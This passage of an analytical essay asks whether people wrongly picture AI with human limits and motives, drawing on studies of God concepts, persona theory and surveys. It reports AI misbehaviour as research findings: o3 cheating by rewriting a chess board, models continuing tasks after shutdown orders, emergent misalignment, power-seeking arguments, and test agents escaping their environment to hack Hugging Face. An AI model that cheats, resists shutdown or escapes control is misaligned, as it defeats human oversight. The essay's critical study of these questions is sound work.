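Even if the students' errors do show how they thought of God, and the results for Uncomp, the fictional supercomputer, also hold up, Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI needs three further assumptions, none of which Barrett and Keil tested. The first is that people who imagine an agent with human limits also imagine it with human motives. The second is that experts who forecast AI make the same kind of error as students who recall a short story. The third is that the resulting predictions are wrong.

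### From human limits to human motives

The recall statements covered place, senses and attention, while Yudkowsky's chapter is mostly about goals. More statements about Uncomp wouldn't have solved this problem, because listeners already knew it had ethics and emotions.

People might misjudge an agent's limits without misjudging its motives, because they may reason about the two differently. They know that anything with a body has to be somewhere, and they could apply this to God or a computer without imagining what it is like to be either. But according to Yudkowsky, people guess what an agent wants by putting themselves in its place.

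Questionnaires about God don't settle whether people who give God one kind of human property also tend to give God other kinds. Shaman and colleagues found a general tendency to anthropomorphise across several kinds of human property, which favours Yudkowsky's view. But their participants rated God as slightly more human-like physically than psychologically, whereas Shtulman and Rattner's participants gave God far more psychological properties than physical ones. Because these results conflict, it is risky to infer what people think about motives from what they think about location.

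The nearest evidence about values comes from *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs* (Epley, Converse and colleagues, 2009), which reports seven studies. In the first four, people's own views on important social and ethical issues consistently correlated more strongly with the views they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people. Some of the samples were nationally representative.

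A correlation like this could mean that believers take their opinions from their religion. In the fifth and sixth studies, the researchers addressed this by changing people's own views. The views that people attributed to God shifted in a similar way, while the views they attributed to other people shifted less consistently. In the seventh study, brain activity was similar when people thought about their own beliefs and about God's, and clearly different when they thought about another person's. This is weaker evidence, since similar activity in a brain area doesn't prove that people are doing the same thing in both cases.

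*The faces of God in America*, a later study of how Americans picture God, treats this as a case of egocentric bias, the tendency to overestimate how much others are like oneself. It also mentions the Greek philosopher Xenophanes's remark that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses.

These findings support Yudkowsky's argument more than the recall task does in one respect, because they are about values. They suggest that people fill in a nonhuman mind's opinions from their own, even more than they do for a neighbour. But at least part of the result has an innocent explanation. A believer who thinks God is always right, and who has just become convinced that some practice is wrong, should conclude that God thinks it wrong too. That inference is valid given the person's beliefs, but it doesn't apply to neighbours, whom nobody takes to be always right, and it wouldn't normally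 apply to a computer.

It might apply to a superintelligent AI, though, if the forecaster assumes that great intelligence brings moral wisdom. Someone who reasons that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see that cruelty is wrong has attributed their own view of cruelty to the AI in the same way. Experiments on believers can't show whether the assumption is true, which is a question for moral philosophy.

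Epley and colleagues' participants also weren't contradicting themselves. Few believers deny that God has moral views, and the researchers accept that God's presumed beliefs may guide people who are unsure of their own, according to the University of Chicago's announcement of the study. Yudkowsky's argument requires people who say that an AI won't share human values and then predict its behaviour as if it did, and neither set of experiments tested whether people do this.

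### From recalling a story to making a forecast

The students who listened to the stories had about two seconds to judge each statement, and nothing depended on their answers. A researcher assessing an AI design can take months, run tests, and show the results to colleagues eager to find mistakes. At first glance, these differences are a good reason to doubt that we can learn much about expert forecasts from the recall task.

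Yudkowsky writes at the start of his chapter that many biases grow stronger under time pressure, when people are mentally busy, or when information is sparse, and he concludes that bias matters more as a problem gets harder. A forecaster has plenty of time but very little information about AI systems that don't exist yet. The extra time may not protect forecasters much, since the students who read the stories at their own pace still gave God human limits.

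Expertise may not protect people much either. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute look back at attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised an infant chimpanzee named Washoe almost as their child, and over several years she learned to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings.

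The psychologist Herb Terrace began with similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. In the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

If this history is right, experts who had thought about their subject for years still read too much of themselves into it. Terrace found this out by counting and by looking for a more ordinary explanation of what he had seen, not by reminding himself that Nim was an ape. Forecasters of future AI can't easily do the same, because there are no recordings of a system nobody has built.

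The kind of forecast also matters. Many forecasts of AI are scenarios in which, for example, a system deceives its developers and then copies itself to other computers. These have a main character and a sequence of events, much like the stories about God, so whatever went wrong in the story task could easily go wrong here. Checking which actions earned a system a high score in training is quite different from imagining a scenario.

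Students did well when they had a printed list of an invented being's powers, but a general warning about God didn't help them. An assessor therefore probably shouldn't rely on reminding herself that AI is alien. She would do better to write down how many copies of the system will run at once, what it can read, and whether it keeps any memory between conversations.

The notes should also spell out consequences, which the description of Uncomp mostly left students to work out. If the system keeps no memory between conversations, for example, the notes should say that it can't bear a grudge over what a user said yesterday. The assessor needs to see this when she reads a scenario in which the system takes revenge on that user.

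The groups of students were small, so the experiment doesn't show that general warnings are useless. The descriptions of the invented beings were also right by definition, because the experimenters had made the beings up. An assessor can list a system's memory and its copies with some confidence, but she can't list what its motives will be, since that is largely what she is trying to find out. So this remedy should work best against mistakes about limits, and least well against the mistakes about motives that worry Yudkowsky.

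### From a biased belief to a false one

A person who assumes every stranger comes from her own town is biased, but she will usually be right while she stays in town. Because of her bias, she would believe the same thing anywhere, so her belief is no evidence of where a stranger comes from. To find out whether it is true, we need other evidence, such as where she is.

In the story task, the experimenters could say what counted as an error because they had written the stories and invented Uncomp. Nobody can check predictions about future AI that way, so Yudkowsky's case that human-like predictions will be false rests on the width of mind design space. Human minds occupy only a tiny circle on his map of that space, so guesses that always fall inside the circle should nearly always be wrong.

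A human trait that is rare among possible AI designs would be unlikely in an actual AI if developers picked designs at random. If only one possible design in a million had the trait, an AI picked at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of having it. But if developers use a method that produces the trait half the time, the chance is one half, however many possible designs lack it. The range of possible designs is a good guide to what an AI will be like only for someone who knows nothing about how it will be made.

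Yudkowsky was writing about AI in general in 2006 and had little information to work from. Developers have since settled on a method that starts by training a program on an enormous amount of human writing.

### AI trained on human writing

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, argues that it is often right to reason about AI systems like Claude in human-like terms. A large language model, the type of program behind Claude, first learns to predict how a text continues. To do this well, it has to represent the people in the text. In the paper's example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue this story sensibly, a program needs some representation of David's ambition and of what Linda doesn't know.

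After this stage, the program can produce a vast range of characters. Developers then train it on conversations in which it answers as a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues say this training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and that users mostly deal with that character. They think it makes sense to ask what the Assistant believes or wants, just as we can ask what David wants. They are warier about asking this of the underlying program, which they compare to an author.

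Their most striking evidence is a result called emergent misalignment. A model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests may go on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the code is about neither. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of person would slip security holes into someone else's program. A malicious person might, and malicious people do other harmful things too. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned, even though the code is the same. This fits their explanation, because a person who writes insecure code on request is only doing what they were asked.

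There is also evidence from inside the models. Researchers have identified internal patterns that are active when a model processes sarcastic or sycophantic human writing, and strengthening these patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or sycophantic. Emotional language is harder to interpret. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing *Pokémon* and seemed to reason worse when it did. Its developers are unlikely to have trained it to do this. But Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the argument, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly, so some of the human manner is deliberate.

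This challenges Yudkowsky's chapter. He is still right that intelligence alone is no reason to expect human traits, but training on human writing is a separate reason to expect them. Someone who predicts an AI's behavior by asking "what would a person do?" could therefore be right by more than luck.

It is less clear how good that chance is. Marks and colleagues mostly explain results that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones. Human writing also includes saints, murderers and fictional robots, so almost any behaviour will match some character. Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their theory.

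An example from Marks and colleagues shows the difficulty. They started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think the goal came from writing about AI risk, where a machine that wants to make paperclips is a stock example. Hardly any human has wanted this, so the reply seems to reflect what people have written about AI. If so, a mistaken picture of AI could partly come true once enough people have written it down. A model trained on many stories like *The Matrix* could play a machine disgusted by humanity, even if the first person to imagine such a machine was mistaken about AI.

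Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, has offered human-like explanations that go beyond the evidence. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might simply have played a bad move.

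They also describe experiments in which researchers tell a model to finish a set of tasks and then, partway through, tell it to shut itself down. When the model sometimes carries on, people take this as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model is inconsistent there too, the alarming interpretation comes largely from the story about shutdown. Barrett and Keil used Uncomp for a similar purpose.

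In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism. They argue that vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few experiments on causes lead researchers to overinterpret what models do. They propose a scale of evidence and a checklist. They examine emergent misalignment, among other topics, so the best evidence for human-like reasoning is disputed.

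Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one, and argue that an actor's behavior on stage is a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere. Marks and colleagues use nearly the same comparison, but they think the Assistant's traits are worth knowing because it is the character the model regularly plays. The two groups disagree about whether that character stays the same from one situation to the next. If training a model on insecure code really does lead to threats in unrelated conversations, at least some traits carry over.

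Marks and colleagues leave open whether the program that plays the Assistant has aims of its own. On one view, it has none and only simulates the character. On another, it has aims that we can't make out, and plays the Assistant because that serves them. If the second view is right, picturing the system as a person would predict its ordinary behaviour well, but could fail badly once its aims conflicted with the Assistant's.

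Good predictions also don't show that a system works the way a person does. In 1996, Garry Kasparov lost a game to the chess computer Deep Blue after it gave up a pawn in what he called a "wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found it by searching through possible moves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the subject, points out that human-like performance need not mean a human-like mind. The resemblance is less of a coincidence in a language model, because it learned from human examples, but it still doesn't show how the model works inside.

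These disagreements became public in September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the episode as a history of rising and falling "civilizations", with "brave comrades" and an AI "delighted" by the brotherhood it had built. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that agents do what their code tells them to do, as water finds its way down a slope. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped to investigate the attack, replied that the agents aren't human but that it is extremely hard to describe what happened without human terms. (Mallen had helped Patel with the essay, though he wasn't one of the investigators.)

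Both errors that Yudkowsky and Soares warn against appear in this dispute. Patel treats an AI as a person by using the word "delighted", unless he left out evidence of delight, and Seth comes close to treating it as a mere machine by comparing it to water. According to Axios, the investigators found the agents recruiting one another and handing out assignments, which water does not do. One can accept that the agents pursued a goal together and still doubt that any of them enjoyed it. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about Deep Blue, which played as though it wanted to win but had no passion for chess.

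A year earlier, Summerfield and colleagues published the criticism that much of the evidence came from contrived fictional scenarios. That part of their criticism doesn't apply to this episode, because the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. The attack doesn't settle how far we should describe what the agents did in human terms.

Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction is compatible with some arguments that an AI has human traits. They object to assuming "without further argument" that an AI has human emotions, and they tell readers to look at how a system is made and how it behaves. Human writing is a large part of how today's systems are made. Someone who expects a human trait for that reason has offered a further argument, whether or not it is a good one.

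### Kind, resentful or hungry for power

People who picture an AI as human may still picture different sorts of human. Some expect it to be kind, and others expect it to take revenge for unpaid work. If Epley and colleagues' findings carry over to AI, people may expect an AI to be as gentle or as ruthless as they are.

Some critics think that the people who warn about AI have made this mistake themselves, by imagining a machine hungry for power. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes this charge in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a polemical survey of speculation about AI. He writes that one family of risk scenarios rests on the assumption that any intelligent actor will try to dominate and exploit others, because natural selection shaped humans and other animals to use their intelligence that way. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Grba sees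 no reason to believe that software built to pursue a set goal would think of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose.

If forecasters did argue like this, they would be making the same mistake as the illustrator whose insect-like alien desires a human woman. But the usual argument treats power as a means. More power and resources would help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them whatever its final goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly predict an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of pursuing its goals or as a step toward them, which doesn't require it to be proud or to want to rule anyone.

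They think a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care. Their worry therefore also differs from the other kind of scenario Grba describes, in which, roughly, a machine carries on without understanding what people wanted.

This is a good reply to the charge as Grba makes it, but it doesn't answer a subtler version. The argument about power needs an AI that pursues its goals over long periods and despite obstacles. Humans do this, and a forecaster could have assumed without noticing that an AI would too, much as the illustrator moved a human preference to an earlier step in his argument. Deep Blue shows that a machine can pursue a goal without human feelings, but its programmers gave it that goal, which was limited to a single game of chess.

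Judging whether an AI would behave like this in the wider world requires evidence about actual systems, and Summerfield and colleagues suspect that some of the people gathering it are too ready to find what they fear. Many of the papers on scheming come from a small, close-knit group of researchers who argue that very powerful AI may arrive soon. But Summerfield and colleagues don't conclude that the fear is groundless. They point out that people constantly scheme to deceive others and gain power, that the text models learn from describes this in detail, and that a model could reasonably be expected to copy it. If models do, a forecaster who simply pictured an ambitious person would be right, though for a bad reason.

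## Do people in fact expect AI to think and want as humans do?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people thinking about God or a fictional computer from the year 4093. Psychologists have since asked people about AI directly. They found that many expect a more intelligent machine to have better values, which bears on the mistake that worries Yudkowsky most.

### Intelligence and good values

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether ordinary people reason as if the orthogonality thesis were false. This thesis, from AI safety, claims that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If it is right, an AI's intelligence is no evidence of whether it is kind. The research question doesn't depend on the thesis being true. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with about 3,900 people, registered their plans in advance, and recruited participants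 for the five main studies from the UK.

In the first main study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Each was told that experts had found the agent's intelligence, or its morality, to be either extremely high or very low. People told that the agent was highly intelligent expected it to be more moral than people told its intelligence was very low did, and the description of its intelligence accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in their morality ratings.

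"Intelligence" can include good judgement in everyday English, so these participants may have taken the word to include some wisdom. In later studies, Myers and Everett told people to think only of how well the agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. They also divided morality into moral competence (knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). A successful con artist, for example, might have plenty of moral competence but very little moral motivation.

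The effect remained under the narrower definition. In one of these studies, 362 people rated an agent of very low intelligence, then rated it again after a breakthrough made it superhumanly intelligent. The breakthrough was a pill for the agent called Tom and an advance in machine learning for the one called OmegaAI. The published coefficients imply the following average changes on a seven-point scale.

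| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The increase in moral competence is reasonable, since an agent that achieves its goals better may also know more about what people condemn. But the definition doesn't support the increase in moral motivation, since a chess program, for example, can improve its play without starting to care about fairness.

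In the final study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how the breakthrough would change the agent. People expected moral motivation to rise by an average of about 0.9 standard deviations for both OmegaAI and Tom.

People do infer good values from high intelligence, and will say so when asked. A forecaster would need to assume the same link to expect a superintelligent AI to share our view of cruelty. But this finding differs from the result for God. The students in 1996 denied that God had human limits, then remembered stories as if God had them. Myers and Everett's participants were stating what they believed about AI, so their answers can't show that people anthropomorphise AI against their own stated views.

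Rating a more intelligent AI as more moral may not even be anthropomorphism. People might believe that intelligence and goodness go together in humans and apply that belief to machines. Myers and Everett consider this explanation but find it hard to reconcile with the larger effects for AI. In their second main study, for example, a breakthrough in intelligence raised the morality rating of Tom, a human, by only about 0.2 points and that of OmegaAI by about 1.1. The explanation remains possible, however, because Tom may have had less room to improve. People probably assume that even a very unintelligent man cares about others, while a very unintelligent machine may not seem to care about anything. Also, in two of the three studies that measured moral motivation separately, the effect on it was about the same for both agents.

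Participants could also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make it behave well, although the story described only a breakthrough in intelligence. Or they may have generalised from AI systems they knew. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI models currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements, which they attribute largely to safety training. Someone who expected this pattern to hold would be roughly right about today's products, but could badly misjudge a powerful model that nobody had trained to be safe.

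All three questions about moral motivation asked only about good motives. Suppose a participant thinks a stupid machine wants nothing and a clever one wants many things, some kind and some selfish. That person would give the clever machine a higher score for moral motivation, but the answers would not show that they also expected selfish motives. A question about spite or ambition would have helped to reveal this.

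The danger ratings suggest that people don't picture a purely gentle machine. In the final study, participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI more trustworthy (by 0.78 standard deviations) but also more dangerous (by 0.46). In the other main studies, greater intelligence either didn't significantly change how dangerous the AI seemed or, as in the table, made it seem slightly less dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence has opposing effects on perceived danger, because a smarter AI seems more able to do harm but less inclined to.

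### The metaphors people choose

Questionnaire answers may not show how people think of AI when they aren't reflecting on it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that surveys tend to treat what people say about a chatbot's consciousness as what they believe, though a person can say that ChatGPT is conscious without believing it. People can also imply consciousness by remarking that a chatbot "cares".

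Some researchers study the language people use about AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." with the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected answers in twelve separate months between May 2023 and August 2024 and kept about 11,800 of them. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Others compared AI to an assistant (8%), a robot (8%), a child (4%) or a friend (2%).

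To measure how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the sentence:

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) ÷ P(it)]

Here P is the probability the model gives to each pronoun. For "AI is a teacher", the model compares "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" with "It is a teacher". Teachers are nearly always people, so "he" and "she" are together more probable than "it". A is therefore greater than zero, and the metaphor counts as anthropomorphic. For "AI is a library", A would be below zero.

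By this measure, human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants increased, while those with computers and search engines declined. Cheng and colleagues treat the metaphors as evidence of implicit perceptions, which people may have trouble putting into words. They cite earlier research in which people treated computers socially without realising that they saw the computers as human-like.

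But people choose their metaphors deliberately and know they aren't literally true. One participant compared AI to a genius friend "who doesn't have a high emotional capacity". Another said it was like a robot that tries to think but has no feelings. The pronoun score would count the comparison to a friend but not the qualification. It also doesn't show which human properties a person has in mind. Someone who calls AI a teacher may mean only that it knows a lot, without implying anything about what it wants.

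Cheng and colleagues also did not compare each person's metaphor with their answer to a direct question about whether AI is human-like. So a human-like metaphor could express a belief the person would readily admit to.

### Machines that sound human

Barrett and Keil's students first heard of Uncomp in the experiment and knew it only from one description. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 900 million weekly users by early 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026). When one of those users describes AI as human-like, they may be describing how a product talks.

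Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how human-like chatbots sound. They had one language model play a user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four systems from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three language models, including the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the replies for human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. All four systems used first-person pronouns and validated the user's feelings in more than half of their messages. In one sample conversation, the simulated user mentions feeling anxious at parties and asks how the chatbot deals with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot answers that it has found taking deep breaths helpful.

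The researchers also tested how human-like behavior affects real people by randomly assigning 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version had instructions to behave in a human-like way often, and the other rarely. Afterwards, participants rated how human-like the chatbot seemed and described it in a short paragraph, which the researchers scored with the same kind of pronoun measure that Cheng and colleagues used.

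People gave the human-like version an average rating of 4 out of 5, and the other version 3.25. If one person were picked at random from each group, there would be about a 71% chance that the one who had talked to the human-like version gave the higher rating (counting ties as half). People were assigned to the versions at random, so the product's behaviour must have caused most of this difference.

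The difference was much smaller in the paragraphs. In the typical description of the human-like version, human pronouns fitted about four times as well as "it", compared with three times for the other version. If the comparison included all 1,101 descriptions, the published test statistic implies only a 52% chance that a description of the human-like version would score higher than one of the other version, where 50% means no difference. That would not be statistically significant, but Ibrahim and colleagues report significance at the .05 level, so they may have left out some descriptions.

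Even the less human-like chatbot got descriptions that fitted "he" or "she" better than "it", but this doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden human-like concept, because English has few words for a helpful conversation that don't also suit a person. A participant who writes that the chatbot was friendly and patient will probably score as anthropomorphising it, though "friendly" may accurately describe its manner. The researchers compared the averages of the two groups. To find a gap like the one for God, they would need to check whether people who rated the chatbot as machine-like then described it as human.

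*Anthropomorphism*, or seeing nonhuman things as human-like, depends on the user as well as the product. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a theory by Nicholas Epley and two colleagues, in which people anthropomorphise more readily when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to understand and predict the thing, and when they lack company. Lonelier people do tend to anthropomorphise chatbots more. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) cites a finding that people who know more about AI anthropomorphise a language model less. If their knowledge is the cause, general surveys will overstate the bias among people who forecast AI for a living. But the findings on loneliness and knowledge are both correlations, and people who already think of AI as a machine may be the ones who choose to study it.

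### Ideas of God and ideas of AI

Using God to learn about AI makes more sense if people think about the two in similar ways. In *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021) argue that they do in one respect, because robots and AI set off the same habits of seeing minds that researchers have used to explain belief in gods and spirits. People sort things into agents, which act for reasons, and objects such as tools, which don't. A robot seems to belong to both kinds, so people treat it as an animal, a toy or a child depending on how it looks. Many people feel some sympathy when someone kicks a robot dog, but not when someone bangs on a keyboard. This account is close to Boyer's theory of how people think about gods. But the paper is a review, and it doesn't test whether the same people make the same mistakes about both.

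The same review describes what may be an error in the opposite direction. In 2017, United Airlines staff had a passenger dragged off an overbooked flight after software selected who should leave. Laakasuo and colleagues suspect that the staff deferred to the software because they believed it was rational and unbiased. They acknowledge that a rigid company hierarchy could also explain what happened. If their suspicion is right, people can overestimate a machine because they think it lacks human weaknesses.

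Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, object that research on how people see artificial beings has mostly measured how different from humans those beings seem. In two experiments, they compared people's ideas of artificial beings with their ideas of gods, because both kinds of being can frighten and attract people. Their objection applies to most of the studies above, since a questionnaire only about how human a chatbot seems can't show that someone thinks of it as an oracle.

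Some people compare AI to God unprompted. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, 141 people, or about 1%, compared AI to a god, usually because it seemed to know everything, and the comparison became more common over time. Zheng and colleagues also liken chatbots to God because they are always available, have no visible body, and will listen in private without judging.

People's ideas of AI resemble their ideas of God less closely in moral character. One of the people who compared AI to a deity added that it lacks "the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair", which few believers would say of God. Myers and Everett's participants likewise rated OmegaAI lower than Tom on moral motivation, although intelligence raised the ratings of both. People may draw on their idea of God's knowledge when they imagine AI, but not on their idea of God's goodness.

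Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 American adults in two studies and found that more religious people were more open to asking AI chatbots for moral advice. They considered whether this was because religious people see minds in chatbots more readily, and measured this in the second study. But their conclusions emphasise two other explanations. The main one is that religious people tend to seek moral advice from many sources, which doesn't require thinking that a chatbot has a mind. To a lesser extent, they also see AI as more of an authority on moral questions.

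AI also has no equivalent of theology. A Christian who says that God is everywhere is repeating a doctrine that churches have taught for centuries, and Barrett and Keil could compare the students' memories with it. Opinions about AI are newer and less settled. Someone who says that chatbots have no feelings, and later says that one was pleased to help, may not have decided whether chatbots have feelings.

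### The missing experiment

No known published experiment repeats the story-recall task with a present-day AI. The studies of AI either ask people for their views or score their choice of words, and neither method shows whether people attribute a human motive to an AI just after saying it lacks that motive.

Such an experiment could begin by asking people whether an AI system can resent being replaced, want gratitude, or attend to only one user at a time. If the questions came at least a week before the stories, they would be less likely to serve as a reminder. The most interesting participants would be those who answered "no".

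They would then read or hear short stories in neutral wording, without the hints that Westh found in the story of the drowning boy. In one story, for example, a travel company uses an AI system to handle its bookings. At nine o'clock, an engineer tells the system that a newer version will replace it the next day. Also at nine o'clock, a customer asks it to move a flight. The system moves the flight.

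| Type of statement | Example | What a false "yes" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Human motive | "The system hoped that the company would change its mind." | The listener gave the system a wish to survive |
| Human attention | "The system read the engineer's message before it turned to the customer." | The listener pictured it doing one thing at a time |
| Nonhuman motive | "The news of the replacement made no difference to the system." | The listener pictured it as indifferent, or accepts anything plausible |
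| Nonhuman attention | "The system dealt with both messages at the same moment." | The listener pictured it doing several things at once, or accepts anything plausible |

None of these statements is in the story, so the right answer is always "no". The nonhuman statements, which Barrett and Keil's task lacked, would help distinguish a human-like picture of the system from a habit of saying "yes". The test would also need base items about the ordinary facts, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often.

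Other groups would get the same story about different characters. One version would be about Dana, a human booking clerk whose employer is replacing her. People would have good reason to assume that Dana hopes to keep her job, so the errors in her group would show how many to expect when it is accurate to picture a character as human-like. Another version would be about an invented being that does the same work, with a description stating that it has no wishes about its own future. The AI group would need an equally long and direct description, because the printed descriptions of Mog, Beebo and Swek may explain much of those readers' success.

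If people who denied that AI has such motives still made more errors about the AI than about the invented being, and mainly erred by giving the AI human traits, the result would match the one for God. It would also cover motives, which the 1996 statements did not. If they made as many errors about one as the other, the story itself would be the more likely cause. If they mostly accepted the nonhuman statements about the AI, that would count against Yudkowsky's account, at least for ordinary readers.

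The groups would have to be larger than Barrett and Keil's. If scores had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, as they did among the students who reflected on God first, each group would need roughly 63 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The groups that heard about God and Uncomp had 15 people each.

Familiarity with chatbots would complicate the results. A participant might remember that the system hoped to stay because they have seen a chatbot write something similar. An experiment could check for this by including a second AI that never converses, such as a program that routes electricity through a power grid. If people gave human motives to the talking system but not to the silent one, the way chatbots talk would explain the results better than a general tendency to picture any AI as human.

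Recalling a story is different from forecasting, so participants could also write what they expect the system to do the next morning, when the engineer arrives to switch it off. Participants who had said that an AI can't resent being replaced, but then wrote that it would lock the engineer out in anger, would be doing what Yudkowsky describes. This would not apply to those who wrote that it would do so because it still had flights to book, since that motive comes from the system's task and requires no human feeling.
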